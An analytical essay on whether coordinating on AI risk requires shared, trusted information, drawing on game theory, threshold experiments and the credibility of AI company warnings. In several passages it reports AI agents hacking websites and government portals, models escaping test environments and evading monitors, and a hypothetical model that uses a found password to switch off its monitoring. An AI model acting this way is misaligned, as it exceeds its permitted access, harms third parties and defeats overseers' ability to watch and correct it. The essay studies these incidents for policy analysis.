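# Shared, trusted information about AI and the prospects for coordinating on its risks

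## The claim and the terms it depends on

Coordination on AI risk means governments, companies and publics adjusting their conduct to one another's so that advanced AI systems are less likely to cause serious harm. They can coordinate through a treaty, a law, an agreement between companies, or just their expectations of what the others will do. One form under discussion is pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has released the model or asked it to do that thing.

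The companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those systems are, and many people do not believe those companies. So writers on AI policy often claim, as earlier writers on democracy did, that people cannot act together on a danger until they share a source of information about it that they trust. The claim is plausible but vague, and different readings of it need different evidence.

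An information channel is a standing arrangement that carries evidence from those who hold it to those who must use it to make decisions. A channel is trusted when parties who otherwise disagree accept its reports as honest and competent. The definition includes competence because a company can report truthfully on a test that it ran badly.

Four kinds of actor matter here. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, are independent of the developers and examine their models, records or practices. Governments make the rules and sometimes inspect. Fortune (2026) described a framework that the US government has kept private, which reportedly includes a 30-day window for reviewing models that developers submit. International panels, such as the one that advises on the *International AI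 Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), assess the science for many governments.

### Where the evidence sits

Outsiders can rarely observe AI danger the way they can observe a rising river, which residents can photograph and a hydrologist can measure without any company's permission. The AI model may be unreleased, the test that exposed the problem ran on the developer's own computers, and the developer owns the logs of what the model did.

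Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that once an AI system is on the market, outsiders learn about it from user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, produces none of these signals. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

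*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) disputes the definition. Under its definition, a model is internally deployed when a lab uses it for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. "Unreleased" is then a separate label for models that only the developer can use. The distinction is worth keeping because outsiders can test a released model, even though they cannot observe its use inside the company, but they can neither test an unreleased model nor observe its use.

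It is hard for outsiders to know how far ahead the unreleased models are. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, each major model spends months inside its company before the public gets it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale and a debate over whether to release such models at all. Sometimes the public sees a model's output but not the model, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The gap may last. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public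 release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it is also unclear whether companies test their internal systems the way they test the ones they sell.

Outsiders do learn of some AI incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an AI startup, detected an intrusion and suspected an autonomous AI agent. A week later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists this incident and several later ones, including one in which Transluce found that AI agents had clumsily tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce noted that the tactics resembled activity it had already traced to OpenAI, but would not confidently attribute the attempts. Outsiders could see that something had happened, but they would have needed a developer's logs to establish whose agent it was and what its instructions had been.

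### From event to joint action

A hypothetical case shows the steps evidence has to pass through. A frontier developer leaves an unreleased model working overnight on a long programming task. The model finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to switch off a monitoring process that was slowing the work. The model finishes the task and nothing breaks, but eleven minutes of activity go unmonitored.

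The event counts as an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, though definitions vary across databases and laws. It is also a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not.

Next comes the record, where somebody has to notice that the log has an eleven-minute gap. Finding such things can take a lot of work. Ortutay recounts that Anthropic found three real break-ins by its models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to evade monitors. Most had caused no known harm in the real world, and some came from tests that the companies had designed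 to provoke misbehaviour, so the total is a poor measure of how much danger there was. It does give an idea of how much sorting has to happen before anyone writes a report.

Suppose an engineer spots the gap and writes a report. Her managers then decide who else sees it, and the company is an interested source, meaning that it gains or loses depending on what its audience believes. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify how firms influence what research is done and who sees the results. A report can also go only to a regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes model providers as increasingly sharing information in private.

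According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them within 72 hours. Public disclosure this year has taken much longer. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and Australians learned of it from their prime minister on 24 September. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

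If the developer in the invented case publishes two paragraphs blaming a configuration error, an outside investigator who wants to check that explanation needs the log, the instructions the model was working under, and preferably the model. The developer may supply all of these and still ask for redactions, the removal of information from the report before publication. How well readers can follow the investigator's reasoning then depends on evidence transparency, the practice of publishing the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can judge it for themselves. Kwon and Casper read the California and New York laws as containing no mechanism for independent verification.

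Public belief is the fifth step. Some readers of the investigator's report will conclude that the model misbehaved, others that the developer was careless with a password, and a few that the company is showing off how resourceful its model is. Readers' beliefs about what other readers believe also matter. A rival developer might accept the whole report but do nothing because it doubts that its competitors accept it. A fact can be widely publicized without being common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

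The last step is joint action. For example, three developers might agree to store the passwords for their monitoring systems where no model can reach them, and a government might write that rule into law. A failure at any earlier step could prevent this. Joint action can also fail after every earlier step has succeeded, if nobody who receives the evidence has the power to act on it. An article in Just Security observes that the California and New York statutes require developers to disclose what their models can do but give regulators no authority to halt deployment.

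### Missing, disputed, presumed fabricated

"We can't trust what we hear about AI" may express any of three complaints, and the people who make them often run them together.

One is that the evidence is missing, either because nobody looked for it or because somebody did and the result was never shared outside their organization. This is the main concern of Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a shared understanding of the risk must come before safety standards. In the invented case, the evidence is missing if no one notices the gap in the log.

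Evidence is disputed when people have it but disagree about what it shows. Ortutay notes that critics of the industry blame many of this year's hacks on poor security at the companies, while others worry that agents could break away and pursue their own agenda. Both groups can accept the same log of what happened. Such disputes easily become arguments about motive. *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, 2026) reported on Irish experts who questioned whether advanced AI could escape human control, and its headline featured the one who dismissed the warning as marketing.

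Evidence is presumed fabricated when the audience takes it as invented or staged before examining it. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, comes close to this. Six days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack, he described the announcement as part of a familiar pattern of scare tactics. He cited a Cornell computer scientist who traces the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. Wilkins left open whether the story would prove true, though the victim's chief executive had publicly supported it. His article falls between disputing the evidence and presuming it fabricated, as much public scepticism about AI seems to.

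The complaints call for different remedies. If evidence is missing, the holder can publish it. If people disagree about what the evidence means, a better experiment might change more minds than publishing more of the same log. A reader who presumes fabrication will discount any further document from the same company and would need evidence that the company could not have produced alone. A provenance record is data, often with a cryptographic signature, showing where a file came from and whether anyone altered it. It can help with this last complaint but hardly with the other two. Because everyone knows that fakes exist, people with something to hide can also dismiss true evidence as fake. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend.

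### Agreement on facts, on values and on action

Even a perfect channel would deliver only facts. People can reach consensus, meaning broad agreement on a factual claim, and still disagree as much as before about what matters and what to do.

Facts and values come apart inside the companies. Employees who know the unreleased models told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. The executives can read the same test results. If the employees are right, the two groups differ over how much risk a given gain is worth. (Some of the employees also think that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, which would be a disagreement about facts. From outside it is hard to tell which is doing the work.)

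People who agree on the facts about closed models, whose workings only the developer can inspect, can still favor different responses. Kwon and Casper start from the fact that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside a developer, and look for ways to extend regulation to cover it. An open letter that the programmer Willison discussed in August 2026 cites much the same fact, that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing, as a reason to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and study.

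People who share a fear that AI systems could seize control can still disagree about what to do. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which comes from people with that fear, opposes holding models back from the public, arguing that a wide gap between public and internal models leaves society less able to understand the technology and react to it. Some insiders in Mills's reporting, alarmed by the loss of control they see in internal tests, would keep the strongest models inside the companies.

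People can also agree on what to do before they agree on the cause of a problem. A critic who blames sloppy security for the recent hacks and a researcher who blames the models could both support stricter isolation of test environments without either having to persuade the other.

### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that no coordination is possible without a trusted channel. Ressa (2021) put it plainly in *Nobel Lecture*, arguing that without facts there is no truth, without truth no trust, and without trust "it becomes impossible to deal with the existential problems of our times". Ressa, a journalist, was speaking about social media and the press, and the problems she named were climate change, the coronavirus and the battle for truth. One clear case of coordination between parties with no channel they all trusted would refute the strong version, but people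 can dispute whether the coordination was real and whether the parties truly lacked such a channel.

The moderate version of the claim is that coordination is rarer and more fragile without a trusted channel. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call reliable information "crucial" to collective action in a crisis. They use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, distribute and assess that information. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, adds that where information is fragile, crises start more easily, escalate faster and become harder to respond to together. She gives the small real-world example of Metro Bank, a British bank that was solvent in 2019 when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw their money. *How Could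 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that weakened trust can obstruct the response to a pandemic or a military crisis, and recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination rather than by the volume of fake material.

No single case can refute the moderate version of the claim. Testing it means comparing cases with and without a trusted channel, which is hard because coordination attempts that never got started leave little trace. Much of the supporting evidence so far comes from workshops on hypothetical crises.

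Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, proposes that a society needs a threshold level of epistemic security to prepare for, or respond to, the crises it faces. She thinks this threshold is rising. Her view allows an intermediate position, in which something like the strong version would hold below the threshold and something like the moderate version would hold above it.

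The conditional version of the claim is that parties need a trusted channel only for agreements that tie conduct to measured danger. The standard example is an if-then commitment, in which a developer agrees to add a certain safeguard, or stop, if its model reaches a certain capability. Somebody has to measure the capability, and the other parties have to believe the measurement. By contrast, the signatories to a flat rule, such as a one-year ban on training runs above a fixed size, could all keep to it even if they disagreed completely about how dangerous such models are.

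They would still want to know that the others were keeping to it. Staff at rival AI companies made this point in a July 2026 letter asking for tools that could verify a slowdown and bind every company at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Evidence of compliance is also information, so an arrangement that carries it is an information channel by the definition above. The conditional version therefore has to be about channels for evidence of *danger*, or it becomes nearly the same as the strong version. The conditional version would be wrong if an if-then agreement held among parties who distrusted the measurements. It would also be wrong if flat rules needed a trusted account of the danger after all, perhaps because few governments or companies will accept the burden of a ban on something they do not believe is dangerous.

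## Why joint action depends on what each party thinks the others know

A developer may not act on a warning if it doubts that its rivals believe the warning too, because slowing down alone would mean giving up a lead without removing the danger. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can be used to work out how confident the developer would have to be that its rivals would also slow down.

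### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | 4 each | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 3, Birch 0 | 2 each |

Alder does better to slow if it is sure that Birch will slow (4 against 3), and to race if it is sure that Birch will race (2 against 0). The outcomes in which both companies slow or both race are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both prefer the outcome in which they slow, but either could last.

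Let *p* be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch slows. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* to Alder, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than two-thirds. If Alder is 60% confident that Birch will slow, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Alder races.

Suppose that a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary always races, since it has no reason to slow. If Alder is convinced of the danger but unsure whether Birch is, the chance that Birch slows cannot be higher than the chance that Birch is convinced. To slow, Alder therefore needs at least two-thirds confidence that Birch is convinced. It may need more, because a convinced Birch might still race if it doubts that Alder will slow. If Alder thinks that a convinced Birch would slow only four times in five, the confidence it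 needs rises to five-sixths.

So both companies can accept the same sound evidence and still race if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is convinced. An evaluator who briefed them separately could easily leave them in this position.

The two-thirds figure comes from the payoffs. Alder loses 2 if it slows and Birch races, and gains 1 if both slow, which gives 2/(2 + 1). If an arrangement guaranteed a company that slowed alone a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, that company would lose only 0.5, and one-third confidence would be enough. Companies that cannot learn much about each other's beliefs could still coordinate if they reduced the loss from slowing alone.

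### Why exchanging messages may not be enough

In theory, Alder and Birch may still fail to act together even if Alder tells Birch about the danger and Birch confirms that it got the message. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that no finite number of confirmations need be enough, and his argument applies here.

Suppose there is a 49% chance that the danger is real, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Alder learns whether it is. If there is no danger, each company does best to race, whatever the other does. If there is, the payoffs are those in the table, and Alder's computer automatically sends a message to Birch's. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and each one that arrives triggers an automatic reply, so the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer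 has sent and makes its choice.

1. If Alder's computer has sent nothing, Alder knows that there is no danger, and races.
2. If Birch's computer has sent nothing, either there is no danger or Alder's message vanished. The chance of a real danger and a lost message is just under 1%, so Birch races.
3. If Alder's computer has sent one message and received no reply, Alder knows that the danger is real. Either its message vanished or Birch's reply did. The lost message is slightly more likely, because Birch could reply only if the message arrived. Alder therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that Birch has heard nothing and will race, as in step 2. The chance that Birch slows is below one-half, when Alder needs two-thirds. Alder races.
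4. If Birch's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, Birch also knows that the danger is real. By the same reasoning, it is slightly more likely than not that the reply vanished and that Alder is in the position described in step 3. Birch races.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. When the danger is real, both companies know about it 99% of the time, and the average exchange is about a hundred messages long. In such an exchange, each company knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, yet both still race. Rubinstein's point is that having many of these layers can be very different from having common knowledge, which requires all of them.

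*Faulty Communication* extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. The second extension seems relevant to AI, where companies and governments meet in overlapping groups that rarely include everyone.

Two chief executives who had exchanged ten confirmations would be unlikely to both race because the eleventh went missing, since people seldom reason through that many layers. The argument also depends on how much a company loses by misplacing its trust. If Alder needed only one-third confidence, the nearly even odds in step 3 would be enough, and the companies could slow after a single message. The e-mail game is more useful as a warning about cases where a company would lose a lot by guessing wrong about a rival than as a prediction that private messages always fail.

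A public announcement can supply all the layers at once. If Alder and Birch hear it in the same room, each sees the other hear it and sees that the other has noticed. This makes a joint slowdown possible, though both racing is still an equilibrium. The announcement also works only if both believe it and each believes that the other does. Without that trust, Alder is roughly where it started. If half the audience takes a developer's warning for marketing, only the fact that the developer issued it becomes common knowledge.

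### Small private doubts

In the e-mail game, one company learns the truth and tries to pass it on. More often, each party has its own imperfect measurement of the danger. Game theorists call this a global game, in which each player gets a private reading of the payoffs with some error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that even tiny errors can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

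In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) give a simple example in which two people decide whether to invest. The example can be restated for two companies deciding whether to slow or race. θ is the advantage of slowing over racing if the rival also slows. If the rival races, the advantage falls by 1, to θ − 1. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both companies know it exactly, it is an equilibrium for both to slow and also for both to race. The game between Alder and Birch fits this pattern, with θ equal to 1/3. Slowing gains 1 if the rival slows and loses 2 if it races, and dividing these payoffs by three gives 1/3 and −2/3.

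Now suppose that each company sees θ only through a private reading with a small random error. A company with a reading below 0 races, since it expects to lose by slowing whatever its rival does. A company with a reading just above 0 thinks its rival's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival's reading is low enough to make it race. At those odds the company expects to lose by slowing, so it races too. The same reasoning then applies to companies with slightly higher readings, and it repeats up to 1/2, where slowing breaks even if the rival is equally likely to slow or race. A similar argument works downward from readings above 1, where slowing is always best, and also stops at 1/2.

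However small the errors are, the only strategy left is to slow if the reading is above 1/2 and race if it is below. When θ is 1/3, Alder and Birch will almost always race, though each is nearly certain that both would gain from slowing together.

According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the surviving choice in any game with two players and two choices is roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which here means treating the rival's choice as a coin toss. Against a coin toss, slowing is worth 2 to Alder and racing is worth 2.5, so racing is the better response, which game theorists call "risk dominant". Morris and Shin find the same cutoff of 1/2 with a very large number of players, so adding more developers would not by itself solve the problem.

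The model may understate how much rivals know about each other. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* lists the criticism that people who need to coordinate usually generate public information as they interact, with market prices as the main example. This information can bring back the multiple equilibria that private errors had removed. AI developers also watch each other's product releases and hiring, but these are better evidence of how fast a rival is moving than of what it believes about danger.

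### What publicity adds

Morris and Shin then give the players a public reading as well as their private ones. If the public reading is precise enough compared with the private ones, both equilibria become possible again, including the one everybody prefers. Even when it is less precise, it affects behaviour more than its information about the payoffs alone would justify, because each player also uses it to infer what the others have probably concluded. They call this the publicity multiplier.

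The effect can persist even when the public reading adds almost nothing to what each player knows. Suppose a public report makes slowing look unattractive, but Alder's private data are so good that it almost ignores the report in its own estimate. Alder still expects Birch's private reading to be slightly closer to the report than its own, and that small difference is enough to make Alder more cautious about slowing.

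Morris and Shin give some empirical evidence, which they describe as mostly anecdotal. Large players in financial markets brief hundreds of people at once on conference calls, and these calls move markets more than separate briefings with the same content. They also cite the economist Michael Chwe's work on Super Bowl television advertising, where advertisers pay unusually high prices per viewer. He found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences sell things people want partly because others have them, such as Macintosh computers and beer. Battery makers have less reason to care whether viewers know that everyone else saw the advertisement.

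For AI, this suggests that giving all the developers a report openly and together would help them coordinate more than sending the same report to each in confidence. If the report wrongly found little danger, sharing it openly would likewise discourage coordination more than sharing it in confidence.

### Experiments on a catastrophe threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people coordinate to avoid a disaster. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play one of four versions of a game. Each version had ten groups of ten players. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

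Each student in a group of ten could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each student 5 cents. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every student lost a large sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

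In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15 per player. A second version kept the threshold but made the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. A third kept the loss at €15 but made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The fourth made both uncertain. After the players had paid, they watched a computerised wheel spin to determine any uncertain values.

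Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. These were eight of the ten that also knew how large the loss would be and all ten that did not. The other two groups failed because a single player in each gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four had left themselves at least an 80% chance of it.

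Groups that knew both the threshold and the loss proposed a target of 152 chips on average and bought 151. Groups that were uncertain only about the threshold proposed a higher target, 166, but bought 77, and 82% of their members gave less than they had pledged.

The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. A player who buys 14 chips instead of 15 saves €1 and loses €15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this sort of situation as one where "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth only 20 cents to the buyer (15 cents from the lower risk plus the 5-cent payment), but it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. The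 players are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by holding back even though all would do better if everyone contributed.

By this reasoning, players have a reason to pay their share only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges, again using ten groups of ten students for each. The second column of the table follows from the payoffs.

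| Threshold (chips) | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the pot | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

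Cooperation fell off sharply where the theory said it would, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. (The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions and should not count as a replication.)

In these games the uncertainty stayed the same, but in practice better evidence tends to arrive late, after people have got used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play for ten rounds. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before round six, some of them learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

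Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions. If the threshold had been $120, the middle of every range, 70% of the groups given the narrow warning would have avoided catastrophe, compared with 40% of those given the wide one and 30% of those given none. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

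### Where the danger starts and how bad it would be

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that a channel should concentrate on where the threshold lies. For AI, that would mean providing evidence about which capabilities, under which safeguards, let a model cause a particular kind of serious harm. A test showing that one model can carry out an attack from start to finish but a slightly weaker one cannot would help more than another estimate of how many people such an attack might hurt.

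But the 2012 experiment was a mild test of uncertainty about severity. If the others were paying their share of a known threshold, a player did better by paying too, as long as the loss was more than €5.25. The uncertain loss was never below €10, so paying was worthwhile wherever the wheel stopped. The players also all accepted the same odds, whereas AI developers and governments disagree about them, and some think the loss may be close to nothing. Those parties would need evidence that crossing the threshold leads to something bad before they would care where it is.

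Severity also affects how precisely the parties need to know the threshold. In the 2014 model, the widest range of possible thresholds that still allows coordination is the loss divided by the net cost of the last chip to its buyer, 95 cents. That range is about 16 chips for a loss of €15 but would be 100 for a loss of €95, so in theory players could have coordinated even when the threshold was anywhere from 100 to 200. Evidence that a disaster would be several times worse than people had assumed could therefore offset uncertainty about the threshold, and so could a cheaper precaution. Because the workable range depends on the loss and the cost of precaution, the ranges that worked in Magdeburg are little guide to how precise AI evaluations would have to be.

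The experiments are also evidence that a trusted channel is not enough for coordination. The students had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them, and they watched the same wheel. Their information was honest and public, but too imprecise to remove the temptation to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need another means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

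### When shared knowledge does not help

In the game between Alder and Birch, a company that raced alone got a payoff of 3, less than the 4 it would get from a joint slowdown. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing for every possible value of *p*. Alder races even if it is certain that Birch is convinced and will slow. Common knowledge of the danger does not change this, and it might make each company more certain that the other will race.

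A penalty of 2 for racing alone would lower the payoff back to 3 and restore the original game. Someone would have to detect the racing before applying the penalty, so the companies would need a trusted channel for evidence of compliance.

Evidence of danger can still matter if it changes how much the companies expect to gain from racing. A developer that expects the first company to build a very powerful system to take the whole market might value racing alone at 5. If a convincing test showed that it would probably lose control of that system, it might lower that value to 3 or less. Two developers in the same race can therefore disagree about which game they are playing, and some of the dispute over whether AI companies could ever slow down together is about this number.

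### When public information does harm

Public evidence influences people partly because they know that others have seen it, and this can give it too much influence. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want their actions to fit the facts and also to be close to everyone else's. Each person has a private estimate of the facts and a public one that everyone shares. If the two are equally precise, someone who cared only about the facts would weight them equally, but someone who cares three times as much about matching others as about the facts gives the public estimate a weight of 80%. Because everyone does this, any error in the public estimate affects everyone's actions, and those actions reflect less of what people know privately. Under some conditions, a more precise public estimate leaves people worse off on average.

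Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that shares the original paper's main title, worked out how strict those conditions are. Making the public reading more precise does harm only if that reading is less than one-eighth as precise as the private readings, and for most values of the weight on matching others it must be even less precise. He thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, the usual application of the model, because they put far more resources into economic data than any private firm. In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but argued that greater public precision could still do harm if the public and private readings share errors.

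Svensson's reassurance is weaker for AI, where the private parties usually know more than the public body. A developer with an unreleased model and all its logs may well have information many times more precise than an outside panel's. The panel and the developers may also share errors if they all rely on the same flawed benchmark. An official finding that a type of model is safe could then lead a company to discount its own worrying results because it expects everyone else to go by the finding.

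However, matching other people has no value for society as a whole in the 2002 model, since one person's gain from it is another's loss. Alder and Birch, by contrast, both gain if they slow together. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of public evidence about AI, and it supports publishing error margins and dissenting results more than it supports keeping reports private.

### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

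The calculation for Alder and Birch assumed that a company that doubts the danger always races. In practice, it might slow because its insurer insists, because it is short of chips, or because it expects a new law. If Alder thinks there is an even chance that Birch is convinced, and that Birch would certainly slow if convinced and would have a one-in-three chance of slowing if not, the overall chance that Birch slows is two-thirds. At that point slowing is as good for Alder as racing, and any further reassurance would make slowing the better choice. Alder needs to predict what Birch will do, and shared belief in the danger is only one possible basis for that prediction.

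The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both support a speed limit. Sunstein sees this as an important source of social stability and a way for people who disagree deeply to show each other respect.

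Agreements like this count against the strong version of the claim that coordination needs a trusted channel. If Alder slows because it fears losing control of its models and Birch slows because it wants to avoid lawsuits, they have coordinated without agreeing on what the danger is. But each still needs a way to know that the other has slowed.

Such an agreement may be harder to maintain than to reach. Sunstein was writing about law, where a court can decide the next case when the parties' reasons diverge. Two developers that had paused for different reasons would have no such court, and would probably disagree about when to start again. Birch might want to resume as soon as a new statute limited its liability, while Alder was still waiting for evidence that it could control the models.

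## Why warnings from AI companies are discounted

A public warning helps people coordinate only if they believe it. How much they should believe a warning from an AI company depends largely on how likely the company would be to give it even if the risk were not real.

### How far a warning should move a listener

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to believe a warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 30% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such models, the developer would warn about 180 of the 200 dangerous ones and 240 of the 800 harmless ones. So 180 of the 420 warnings would be true, and a listener who hears one should raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%.

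Now suppose the developer gains from sounding alarmed and would warn about 80% of harmless models. That would produce 640 false warnings. Only 180 of the 820 warnings would be true, so the listener's estimate should rise only to about 22%. The listener would learn almost nothing from a warning, even though the developer is as good at spotting danger as before.

Two people can therefore start with the same view of AI, hear the same warning and end up at 43% and 22%, just because they disagree about the developer's motives. Arguments about motive are more legitimate than they may look, because they are about the second number in the calculation.

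If a developer that usually warns says nothing, its silence can be more informative than a warning. The silence should lower the listener's estimate from 20% to 11%, whereas a warning would raise it by only two points. Similarly, when a company nearly always reassures its customers, an admission of danger is much more informative than another reassurance. AI companies' statements are hard to interpret partly because the companies have motives both to warn and to reassure.

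Extra warnings help only if they are independent. Three independent warnings of the first kind would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 87%, while three of the second kind would raise it to 26%. Three chief executives who share the same incentive, or who have read the same essay, may add little to what one of them said.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make freely and a listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much of this talk a listener can believe when the speaker's goals differ slightly from the listener's.

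In a simple model, the danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 1. A government wants restrictions that match the danger. A developer knows the true level but wants restrictions 0.1 stricter, perhaps because restrictions hurt its smaller rivals more. If the government believed its reports, the developer would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. The government would expect this and subtract 0.1, the developer would then add more, and soon the government could not believe any exact figure.

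The government can still believe a vaguer message. The developer reports "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the government responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants restrictions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. It therefore prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, and has no reason to lie. "Low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, but "high" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide, so a source that leans towards alarm can be fairly precise when it reassures people, but its warnings are vague. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 stricter than the government did, the government could learn nothing from its statements.

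A statement is more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it, provided that the sacrifice is harder for someone who does not mean it. Suppose that one researcher in ten would resign over a real danger and only one in a hundred would resign when there was none. Resignations would be rare either way, but one resignation should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 71%. Opening a company's records to inspectors works similarly, since it hurts an honest company much less than one whose records contradict its press releases.

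But a researcher who is honestly mistaken gives up as much by resigning as one who is right, so the sacrifice filters out only people who are pretending. If one in twenty would resign over a danger that did not exist, the resignation should raise the listener's estimate only to 33%.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and wrote that, if anything, executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

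About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

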